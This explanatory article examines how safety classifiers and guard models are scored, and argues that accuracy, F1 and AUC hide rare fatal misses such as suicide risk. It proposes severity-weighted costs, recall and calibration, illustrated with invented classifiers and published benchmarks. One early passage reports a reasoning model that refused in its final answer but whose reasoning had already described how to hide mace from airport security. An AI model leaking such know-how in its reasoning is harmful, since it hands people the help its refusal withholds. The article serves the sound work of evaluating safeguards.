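# Severity-weighted metrics for safety classifiers where a single miss can be fatal

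## Safety classifiers, their errors and the usual scores

A safety classifier is a model that scores text or other content for danger so that a company can block it, send it to a human reviewer or let it through. Companies run these classifiers on social media posts, users' requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. The classifiers sometimes flag harmless content and sometimes pass dangerous content. What they wrongly pass ranges from a crude insult to a message from someone about to take their own life, and the usual scores count each as one miss. Researchers disagree about whether these scores are good enough and, if not, what should replace them.

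### What the classifiers are for

Much recent research concerns guard models, which are safety classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) separates judging whether a user's request is unsafe from judging whether the model's answer is unsafe given that request. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps can also be checked for unsafe content. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide mace from airport security. The model refused in its final answer, but its reasoning had already described how to do it. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran 18 guard models on all three kinds of text, and 14 did best on requests, less well on final answers and worst on the reasoning.

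Platforms and app developers use the same technology on content from their users. OpenAI's developer guide to its moderation models suggests filtering the content, routing it to a reviewer, or intervening with the account that submitted it.

In suicide prevention, a miss can be fatal. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme that lets adult users name a friend or relative in advance. When automated monitoring flags a conversation that suggests a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. A small trained team then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. The contact receives a short message only if the reviewers share the concern. A week later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced updates for recognizing risk that emerges over time through subtle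 or changing cues.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that only 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that only 0.15% of weekly users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers output a score, commonly between 0 and 1. The simplest way to turn that score into an action is to set a threshold, flagging every item that scores above it and passing the rest. *OpenAI moderation*, a documentation page from the software company Mozilla.ai, describes a typical rule, under which content fails if OpenAI's model flags it or if its highest score in any category of harm exceeds the developer's threshold.

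Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous items but also flags more harmless ones. Each threshold gives the classifier one pair of error rates, called its operating point. Two companies can therefore run the same classifier and miss quite different numbers of dangerous items because they set different thresholds.

Tuning a classifier's threshold only works if its scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict were zero or one, which left almost no room for tuning. When the researchers limited the model to flagging 1% of harmless items, its recall (the share of dangerous items it flags) fell to about a tenth of its original value.

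A safety classifier can also defer a case instead of blocking or allowing it. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a policy under which the guard model decides only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise defers to a human or a stronger model. One version scored very well on the cases it decided, but it would have deferred most cases and kept only a small set of easy ones.

An operator may also attach several actions to one detection, each with its own threshold. In June 2025 OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and suspended the account, but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데*, a legal column on the South Korean news site iNews24, OpenAI's position is that the conversations justified a suspension but did not meet its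 higher internal standard for a police report. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on suits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. Any failure to act came after the flag, so a score for the classifier alone would count this case as a success.

### Likelihood, severity and confidence

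People who read a classifier's score often confuse three quantities. The first is the probability that the item is dangerous, meaning the share of similar items that really are. The second is severity, which is how bad the harm would be if a dangerous item got through. The third is the classifier's confidence, which may not match how often it is right.

Suppose someone writes "I won't need my things after Friday." Most people who write that are probably moving house, so the likelihood of danger is low. For the few who are planning suicide, the severity is as high as it can be. The classifier might give the message a score of 0.02 or 0.97, depending on what it learned in training.

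Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences: "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, but a reader might well consider the second more severe. The filters in that guide block on probability alone. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the company's cloud platform, describes filters that score probability and severity separately, so either can be high while the other is low. In one sample result, a piece of dangerous content scores 0.95 for probability and 0.43 for severity. The default method on that platform uses both scores through the programming interface, but the web console offers only the probability score.

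OpenAI's moderation scores show how easily people confuse confidence, probability and severity. The company's current guide describes each score as the model's confidence that the content belongs to a category. Earlier documentation, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, adds that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities." Mozilla.ai's page nevertheless presents them as probabilities. In another thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer treats the scores as a scale of severity, wondering whether 50% or more for sexual content means pornography or a woman in a short skirt.

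A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right about 80% of the time on items to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Lek and colleagues found an average error of 0.0875 for their own guard model and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in their comparison. A guard can therefore separate safe from unsafe content well even when its confidence is off by about 14 percentage points on average.

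A classifier's score is not a reliable guide to severity. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 988 responses and had people check a severity level for each, with levels 1 to 4 for harmful content. They then measured the probability that guard models gave to the word "unsafe." For two existing guards, LlamaGuard3 and MD-Judge, the average probability did not rise steadily with severity, and LlamaGuard3 averaged above 0.9 even at the lowest harmful level. The test set had 279 queries with more than one response. LlamaGuard3 ranked the responses in a different order from their severity for 56 of these queries, and the researchers' own model, which they had trained on severity levels, did so for 80. Raising the threshold on such a score therefore does not reliably keep the most severe items and drop the trivial ones.

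### Four outcomes and seven measures

Once a threshold is set, every item falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a dangerous item that the classifier flags. A false negative (FN), or miss, is a dangerous item that it lets through, and a severe miss is a miss of the gravest kind. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a harmless item that it flags. A true negative (TN) is a harmless item that it lets through. The common measures all use these counts, except AUC, which uses the scores themselves.

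- Recall is the share of dangerous items that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous: TP / (TP + FP).
- The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- Prevalence is the share of all items that are dangerous, whatever the classifier does with them: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN).
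- Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier gets right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or equivalently 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- AUC is the probability that a random dangerous item scores above a random harmless one: the number of dangerous–harmless pairs in which the dangerous item scores higher, with ties counting half, divided by the number of all such pairs.

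AUC, short for "area under the curve," is the area under a plot of recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It measures how well a classifier ranks items, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all describe decisions at one threshold, and a classifier that ranks items well can still make poor decisions. Lek and colleagues measured ranking on ToxicChat, a test set of user conversations with chatbots, using a variant of AUC based on precision and recall. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored highest, at 90.5 out of 100, while their own model scored 84.5. At a threshold of 0.5, however, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 69.0 and their model's was 77.6.

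Prevalence is a property of the traffic, not the classifier, but it affects several of the other numbers, especially precision. It differs greatly between tests and real use. In Wu and colleagues' test set, 57% of the requests are unsafe, whereas OpenAI estimated that one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thoughts.

### Classifiers A and B

In an invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 990,000 are harmless, 9,900 are mildly harmful and 100 could lead to a death, so the prevalence of harm is 1%. Classifier A catches 95% of the mild cases and 40 of the 100 severe ones. Classifier B catches 80% of the mild cases and 98 of the severe ones. Each raises 990 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

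| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases caught, of 9,900 | 9,405 | 7,920 |
| Severe cases caught, of 100 | 40 | 98 |
| True positives | 9,445 | 8,018 |
| False negatives (misses) | 555 | 1,982 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 990 | 990 |
| True negatives | 989,010 | 989,010 |
| Accuracy | 99.85% | 99.70% |
| Precision | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 94.5% | 80.2% |
| F1 | 0.924 | 0.844 |
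| Severe misses | 60 | 2 |

Classifier A scores higher than B on accuracy, recall and F1, and slightly higher on precision, but it lets through 60 messages that could lead to a death, while B lets through 2. Mild cases outnumber severe ones by 99 to 1. A catches 1,485 more mild cases than B, which outweighs the 58 more severe cases B catches in any score that counts them equally. These figures don't show which classifier has the higher AUC, because they cover only one operating point for each. A's AUC could be anywhere from 0.944 to almost 1, and B's from 0.801 to almost 1.

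Accuracy can also be high when a classifier misses every harmful message. A classifier that flags nothing gets every harmless message right and scores 99.0%, less than a percentage point behind both A and B, but its recall is zero. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this problem in models that predict whether an AI agent's next actions will be risky. Their accuracy could stay fairly high while they missed many of the risky cases, because most of the actions were harmless.

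The gap between A and B is deliberately large, and the published example shows a much smaller one. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, GPT-4o detected 76.5% of the harmful responses overall and the guard model ShieldGemma detected 75.5%. At the highest severity level the order reversed, with 93.3% for GPT-4o and 94.3% for ShieldGemma. That one-point difference is only a handful of responses, so the reversal could easily be noise. Some guard models did worse on the most severe responses than on those one level below, which is a stronger warning. LlamaGuard2, for example, detected 73.4% of responses at level 3 and 65.6% at level 4.

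Researchers disagree about which measure should decide between A and B. Some keep to accuracy, F1 and the other averages, which favour A. Others weight each error by its severity and choose the classifier with the lower total. A third approach is to fix the false-alarm rate at a level the service can tolerate and compare recall there. A and B already have the same false-alarm rate, so the result depends on whether recall is measured over all dangerous messages or only the severe ones. Some judge a classifier by the category it handles worst, where A catches 40% and B catches 80%. Others would test the whole system, with its reviewers, its other safeguards and people trying to get past them, on the grounds that no score for the classifier alone can show how many of those 100 messages would end in harm.

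## The case for accuracy, F1 and other averages, and where they mislead

Accuracy, F1 and AUC weight all dangerous items equally, which is why Classifier A scores better on accuracy and F1 despite its 60 severe misses. Developers of guard models still report these averages first, for some good reasons.

### What averages have going for them

An average uses every item in the test set, which makes it steady. Classifier A's overall recall is computed from 10,000 dangerous messages and its recall on severe ones from only 100, so a few lucky catches would change the second figure much more than the first. In *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of language models as content moderators, Hu (2026) ranked five models by macro-F1 on the full test set and then on random subsets of it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for spotting harmful items and the F1 for spotting harmless ones. With 50 items from each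 of seven benchmarks, 92% of the subsets gave the same order as the full set, and with 100 from each, all of them did. The models' scores were far apart, ranging from 0.44 to 0.82, so ranking models with closer scores would take more items.

Averages also let researchers avoid arguing about how much worse one harm is than another. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) is best known for its attack on AUC, but Hand counts it as a merit that AUC requires no choices from the user, so different researchers get the same result from the same data. Hand describes the relative cost of misses and false alarms as typically extremely difficult to determine, even in financial services, where one might expect it to be easy.

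Another advantage of F1 and AUC over accuracy is that a classifier can't do well on them by flagging nothing. Such a classifier has no true positives, so its F1 is zero. A classifier that gives every message the same score has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces F1 to a 1979 book on information retrieval, the study of search systems. Someone searching for documents cares about the relevant ones, not the huge number of irrelevant ones the system correctly left out, so F1 ignores true negatives. This suits safety classifiers because most of their traffic is harmless.

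F1 gives much less protection against a classifier that flags everything. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information about its items gets its highest expected F1 by flagging all of them. In the invented service, flagging everything would give an F1 of only 0.02, because 99% of the flags would be false alarms. But it gives 0.67 on a test set that is half dangerous, and 0.73 on the requests in Wu and colleagues' test set, 57% of which are unsafe, so a respectable F1 on such a test set may require no skill.

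### How developers report them

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open models that classify content against a written policy. It first reports accuracy on an internal test, in which a model gets an item right only if it matches the reference labels under every policy supplied. The larger model scored 46.3%. For two public test sets, the report gives only F1, on which the larger model scored 82.9% and 79.3%. Readers can compare the second score, from ToxicChat, with the 77.6 that Lek and colleagues measured for their own guard model on that benchmark. F1 doesn't show whether a model mostly raises false alarms or mostly misses harm.

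*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that reasons in internal numerical states instead of written text. Its headline safety result is a gain in mean F1 of up to 1.76 points over an earlier guard, GuardReasoner. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 84.91, the highest in the comparison. Liu and colleagues calculated this score by averaging F1 across benchmarks, weighted by number of test items, and then averaging the results for three tasks: spotting harmful requests, spotting harmful responses and recognizing refusals. A third of the score therefore comes from recognizing refusals, which are harmless. On harmful requests alone, one configuration of Qwen3Guard scored higher, with 83.72 against 82.82. The weights in the average depend on benchmark sizes and the number of tasks, not on how much harm a miss could cause.

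Habit partly explains why these measures are used. Christen and colleagues found many papers that give no reason for using F1, or only that others in the field use it. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, cite a meta-analysis in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates, which are one minus accuracy. They also ran four classifiers on two data sets and ranked them by ten measures. The order could change radically from one measure to the next, so someone who chooses a measure out of habit may well end up with the wrong classifier.

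### The price hidden in F1

F1 needs no severity weights from the user, but it does set a price on a miss. Let P be the number of dangerous items, TP + FN. The formula for F1 then becomes

F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + P)

Suppose a classifier catches one more dangerous item and raises k more false alarms. The numerator grows by 2 and the denominator by 1 + k. The fraction keeps its value only if 2 / (1 + k) equals the old F1, so

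k = 2/F1 − 1

F1 stays the same when one extra catch comes with 2/F1 − 1 extra false alarms. For Classifier A, with an F1 of 0.924, that is about 1.16 false alarms. The number is the same whether the extra catch is a crude insult or a message from someone about to take their own life.

The rate also depends on the classifier's F1. It is 1.37 false alarms per catch for Classifier B, 3 for a classifier with an F1 of 0.5 and 19 for one with an F1 of 0.1. As a classifier improves, another catch is worth fewer false alarms, even though a miss does the same harm. Accuracy at least has a constant rate of one false alarm per catch.

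Classifier A's F1 barely depends on how many severe messages it catches. With everything else held fixed, its F1 is 0.922 if it catches none of them and 0.928 if it catches all of them. That difference is smaller than many of the gains researchers report between one guard model and the next. If A also missed the 40 severe messages it now catches, but raised 47 fewer false alarms, its F1 would go up very slightly.

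AUC has the same weakness. Severe messages make up 1% of the dangerous ones, so they appear in 1% of the pairs that AUC compares. A classifier could rank every severe message below every harmless one and still have an AUC of 0.99 if it ranked every mild case above every harmless message.

The exchange rate also determines the threshold. Flagging an item with probability s of being dangerous adds, on average, s catches and 1 − s false alarms. This helps F1 only if s × k is at least 1 − s, which means that s must be at least 1/(1 + k), or F1/2. Lipton and colleagues proved that a calibrated classifier maximizes F1 when its threshold is half the best F1 it can reach. If Classifier A were calibrated and 0.924 were its best F1, its threshold would be 0.46. A crisis service would probably not choose that threshold deliberately, because it would let through a message with a 40% chance of coming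 from someone about to die.

When the severity of each type of error is fixed, the best threshold for flagging an item depends only on those severities. The threshold that maximizes F1 also depends on the other items in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 0.1 probability of being positive. The classifier should flag it if it is the most likely positive in its batch, but not if many others have a probability of 0.5, because the best F1 is then about 0.67 and the threshold about 0.33. A safety classifier that maximizes F1 might therefore flag a message when few others look dangerous, but not flag the same message when many do.

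A common remedy is to weight recall more heavily than precision. The original measure controls this weighting with a parameter, β, which is 1 in F1. With β = 2, the same derivation gives an exchange rate of 5/F2 − 1, or about 4.3 false alarms per catch for Classifier A. But this raises the penalty for missing an insult as much as the penalty for missing a suicidal message. It also widens A's lead over B, to 0.936 against 0.818, because A catches more of the dangerous messages overall.

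### Whether AUC treats classifiers alike

Hand argued that AUC contains a hidden assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that this assumption changes from classifier to classifier. If the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm is known, some threshold gives the lowest total harm. That ratio is usually unknown in advance, so it makes sense to average the lowest harm over a range of plausible ratios. Hand showed that AUC amounts to such an average, but that the weight on each ratio depends on how the classifier's own scores are spread.

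Suppose two calibrated guards screen the same traffic, and one gives most messages a score near 0.01 while the other gives most a score near 0.001. A threshold of 0.01 is best when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.001 is best when it is 999 times as bad. AUC therefore mostly measures the first guard's performance at ratios near 99 and the second's at ratios near 999, even though the severity of a fatal miss does not depend on which guard was running. Hand compared this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. He proposed the H-measure as an alternative, which applies the same distribution of these ratios to every classifier.

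In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) attributed the problem to Hand's assumption that operators always pick the best threshold for their costs. They consider this too optimistic, since the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen item and treat all cost ratios, expressed as proportions from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Expected loss then falls linearly as AUC rises, with the same line for every classifier. In the version that folds prevalence into the costs, the loss is (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4. Even a perfect ranking leaves a loss of 1/4, because a random threshold is usually a bad one. Their result makes AUC a consistent measure for an operator who ignores the costs when setting the threshold.

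In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) extended this into a general answer, which is that the right measure depends on how the operator will set the threshold. They calculated the expected loss under three ways of setting the threshold for two models, a naive Bayes model with an AUC of 0.79 and a decision tree with an AUC of 0.67.

| How the operator sets the threshold | Matching measure | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree |
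|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | Accuracy | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| By the costs, treating scores as probabilities | Brier score (mean squared error of the scores) | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By the costs, adjusting the share of items flagged | AUC | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The model with the higher AUC performs better only under the third method. A company that leaves its guard at the default threshold of 0.5 would do better with the decision tree.

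These results again treat every cost proportion as equally likely, which is a poor fit for lethal harm. Half the weight falls on cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 1% on cases where a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. For messages about suicide, most people would probably put the true ratio in that last 1%.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure ...?*, showed that Hand's objection holds even without any mention of costs. But they accepted one exception. When staff can examine only a certain share of cases, as in medical screening or fraud detection, different classifiers can reasonably have different thresholds, and AUC then treats the classifiers alike. AUC still gives every share from none to all the same weight, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate.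 A team that can read 10,000 of a million messages does not need to know how the classifier would perform if the team read 500,000. Once the share is known, Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend measures based on the four counts.

Both sides agree that AUC is a sound measure of ranking, but they disagree about whether it can be used to choose a classifier for a particular job. Even on its defenders' assumptions, AUC is a weak guide for a service trying to prevent rare deaths.

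### Good averages and opposite errors

Hu built Safety-Flag mainly to show what accuracy and F1 leave out. The benchmark combines seven public test sets covering broad harms, harmless prompts that look dangerous, immoral actions, adversarial prompts, offensive dialogue and hate speech without slurs. Hu took about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful, and reduced every label to "flag" or "do not flag." To check the labels, Hu had two language models relabel 150 items without seeing the originals, and both sets of new labels closely matched them. Hu then tested six general-purpose open models, four guard models and three reference models, giving the general-purpose and reference models the same prompt. Most of the open models are small and several generations old.

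| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | False-alarm rate | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 0.843 | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 0.824 | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 0.793 | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 0.733 | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 0.639 | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 0.443 | 84.8% | 7.7% |

The top two rows are the most useful for someone choosing a classifier. gpt-4.1-mini beats Gemma on both averages but misses more than three times as many harmful items. At the bottom of the table, Llama flags nearly everything and OLMo misses more than half of the harmful content. Macro-F1 puts OLMo well ahead of Llama. Ordinary F1, which scores only the harmful class, would reverse that order, with Llama at about 0.67 and OLMo at about 0.59 based on the table's error rates. A classifier that flagged every item on this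 balanced test would also score about 0.67.

Repeating the runs with different random seeds barely changed the models' error rates, and dropping any one of the seven test sets did not change their order from over-flagging to under-flagging. But OLMo had more false alarms than misses on one of the seven, contrary to its average tendency. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag," Gemma and OLMo each switched between over-flagging and under-flagging on two of the three test sets tried. On the moral-judgment items, OLMo went from missing 80% of the harmful cases to missing 2%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. An operator who changes the wording or layout of a prompt should therefore measure both error rates again.

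All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, which averaged 32.9% on the six test sets that Hu used for this comparison. WildGuard and Aegis also missed fewer harmful items (10.9% and 16.7%, against an average of 18.2% for the general-purpose models), although both had trained on data that overlapped with one of the test sets. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed more, at 34.5% and 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harms in BeaverTails, the test set with the broadest range. It also had the lowest false-alarm rate of the four, 3.8%, so choosing a guard by false alarms alone would mean choosing the one that missed the most harmful items.

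Hu also tested whether a model's confidence could make up for its errors. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Dividing each model's raw scores by a single fitted number cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it did not change any decision. Sending a human the half of the items that the model was least confident about reduced the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo, which made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

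Separating misses from false alarms does not settle which model is best. Hu combined the two error rates into an expected cost and found that the model with the lowest expected cost changed with prevalence and with the weight given to a miss. When at most 5% of the content was harmful and both errors were weighted equally, that model was OLMo, despite missing more than half of the harmful items. Under those assumptions, a classifier that flagged nothing would have an even lower expected cost, which is the same problem accuracy has. Safety-Flag also has no severity levels, so its miss rates would not reveal a classifier that, like A, does well on insults and badly on threats to life.

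### Where an average is enough

Averages work well for checking whether a change has made a classifier worse overall. Liu and colleagues wanted a guard that was faster than GuardReasoner, and at 8 billion parameters they cut the time per decision from 792 to 57 milliseconds. Mean F1 rose from 83.95 to 84.91, which is good evidence that the speed-up did no general damage. AUC is useful before developers choose a threshold, because it measures how well a model ranks dangerous items above harmless ones. When all misses do similar harm, weighting them equally doesn't distort the result. An insult filter could reasonably accept about one false alarm for each extra insult it catches, and Classifier A, which catches 95% of the mild cases, is the better choice for that job.

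## Pricing each error by its severity

Accuracy, F1 and AUC all give a miss some weight, but nobody chose that weight with suicide or violence in mind. In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, the operator first states how bad each kind of error is and then picks the classifier with the lowest expected cost. These costs need not be financial, and in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

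Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that evaluation should always reflect the consequences of a classifier's decisions. In criminal sentencing, for example, accuracy gives a wrongful imprisonment the same weight as a wrongful release. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

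### From a cost matrix to a threshold

Elkan puts the costs in a matrix, with a row for each decision and a column for each true state. In the simplest version, correct decisions have a cost of zero.

| | Message is dangerous | Message is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flag it | 0 | C_FP |
| Let it through | C_FN | 0 |

Here C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If a message has probability p of being dangerous, flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and letting it through costs p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

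p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The probability threshold for flagging a message is 50% if a miss is as bad as one false alarm, and 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. A service using the lower threshold should flag "I won't need my things after Friday" even if there is only a 2% chance that the writer is planning suicide.

The formula also gives the severity ratio implied by a threshold: for a calibrated classifier, threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, notes that developers usually leave the threshold at 0.5, which implies a ratio of 1. For two of the guards it tested, F1 was highest at a threshold of around 0.1. That would imply a ratio of about 9, but this ratio comes from maximizing F1, not from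 assessing harm.

A single threshold is not enough when some misses are much worse than others. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20, refusing a thief gains it $20, approving an honest payment earns it 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent payment loses it the full amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if the probability is above about 4%.

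Suppose a messaging service assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 1 to a missed insult and 1,000 to a missed threat to life. If a message has a 30% chance of being an insult and is otherwise harmless, the expected loss is 0.3 for letting it through and 0.7 for flagging it, so the service should let it through. If a message has a 1% chance of being a threat to life and is otherwise harmless, the expected loss is 10 for letting it through and 0.99 for flagging it. The service should flag this second message, even though it is much less likely to be harmful. To support these decisions, a classifier has to give a probability for each level of severity rather than a single probability of harm.

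Putting a zero in the matrix for a correctly flagged message can be a mistake, because reviewing a flagged message takes staff time whether or not the message is dangerous. The cost of that time belongs in both cells of the top row. Elkan found a similar error in a public data set on German loans. The data set's matrix listed a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank ends up with the same cash in both cases. The mistake hardly matters when a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a review. When a miss costs only twice as much, the correct threshold is 1/2, but the matrix with zeros gives 1/3.

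### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The rule compares a probability with a threshold based on the severity of each error, so it fails if the probability is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives each message in a group a score of 0.05%, but 2% of them are dangerous. With a threshold of 0.1%, the service would let all of them through.

A guard that was well calibrated in testing can be badly calibrated in use, because dangerous messages are much rarer in real traffic than in test data. Elkan derived a correction that assumes only the prevalence has changed. In the hypothetical service, 1% of messages are dangerous, so if the guard was calibrated on data that were half dangerous, a score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of only 1%. To flag messages at a true probability of 0.1%, the service would have to set the guard's threshold at about 9%. Setting it at 0.1% would cause far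 more false alarms than the stated error weights justify.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on requests and 11.4% on responses. On requests designed to trick a model past its safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. Some newer guards are much better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports a calibration error of 4.3% for a guard that gives its verdict without reasoning first, and 1.5% after its scores were rescaled with a single fitted number.

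Even 1.5 percentage points is 15 times a threshold of 0.1%. The average is also a poor measure of error at the very low probabilities that matter here, because a calculation with ten bins groups a message with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous with one that has a 9% chance. Lek and colleagues therefore also counted the items a guard got wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard made substantially more of these errors than their own model.

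For models that rank items well but give poor probabilities, Elkan recommends choosing the threshold by trial on labelled data. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) compares three ways of keeping errors among the passed items within a fixed budget. The simplest sets the threshold equal to the budget, which assumes exact calibration and leaves no margin for a small sample. The other two tune the threshold on held-out data, and one adds a statistical safety margin.

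Another common approach is to change the training data so that the usual threshold of 0.5 gives the right decisions. Elkan showed that if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should keep one in 1,000 of the harmless examples, or reduce their weight by the same factor. But Elkan argued that this has little effect on the models that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, and recommended training on the original data and accounting for severity afterwards.

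### Severity-weighted error and recall

To compare classifiers by severity, an evaluator gives each test item a weight. Severity-weighted error is the total weight of the items a classifier gets wrong, divided by the total weight of all items. Severity-weighted recall covers only the dangerous items:

severity-weighted recall = weight of dangerous items flagged / weight of all dangerous items

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) uses the same measure under the name "Cost Detection Rate." It also reports ordinary recall on near misses and collisions alone. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, uses a severity-weighted F1. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gives life-safety items three times the weight of general ones.

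In the invented example, let a mild miss have a weight of 1 and a severe miss a weight of w. Classifier A misses 495 mild cases and 60 severe ones, and Classifier B misses 1,980 and 2, so

cost of A's misses = 495 + 60w

cost of B's misses = 1,980 + 2w

B is better when 58w is more than 1,485, that is, when w is above about 25.6. Both classifiers raise 990 false alarms, so the weight given to a false alarm doesn't affect the comparison.

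| Weight of a severe miss (w) | Cost of A's misses | Cost of B's misses | A's weighted recall | B's weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 555 | 1,982 | 94.5% | 80.2% |
| 24 | 1,935 | 2,028 | 84.3% | 83.5% |
| 100 | 6,495 | 2,180 | 67.4% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 60,495 | 3,980 | 45.0% | 96.4% |

A is still narrowly ahead at w = 24, but B is ahead by more than 50 percentage points at w = 1,000. As w increases further, each classifier's weighted recall approaches its ordinary recall on severe cases, which is 40% for A and 98% for B.

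A large weight makes the score depend on very few messages. At w = 1,000, one severe message changes weighted recall by 0.9 percentage points, as much as 1,000 mild ones. Weighted recall also ignores false alarms, so a classifier that flags everything scores 100%. It needs to be reported with the false-alarm rate or combined with a penalty for false alarms.

### Weighted Accuracy

Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, propose a measure that includes both errors. Weighted Accuracy is ordinary accuracy with a different weight for dangerous and harmless items. If a miss costs as much as R false alarms, P is the number of dangerous items and N the number of harmless ones, then

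Weighted Accuracy = (R × TP + TN) / (R × P + N)

Weighted Accuracy equals one minus the classifier's total penalty as a share of the highest possible penalty, when correct decisions carry no penalty. The classifier with the highest Weighted Accuracy therefore always has the lowest total penalty, provided that the penalty is the same for every miss and the same for every false alarm.

In one worked example, 20 of 100 items are dangerous, and a miss carries nine penalty points while a false alarm carries one. A classifier that flags nothing has an accuracy of 80%, but its 20 misses add up to 180 of a possible 260 points, so its Weighted Accuracy is about 31%. Another classifier that catches 15 of the 20 dangerous items and raises 30 false alarms has an accuracy of only 65%, but its errors add up to 75 points, so its Weighted Accuracy is about 71%.

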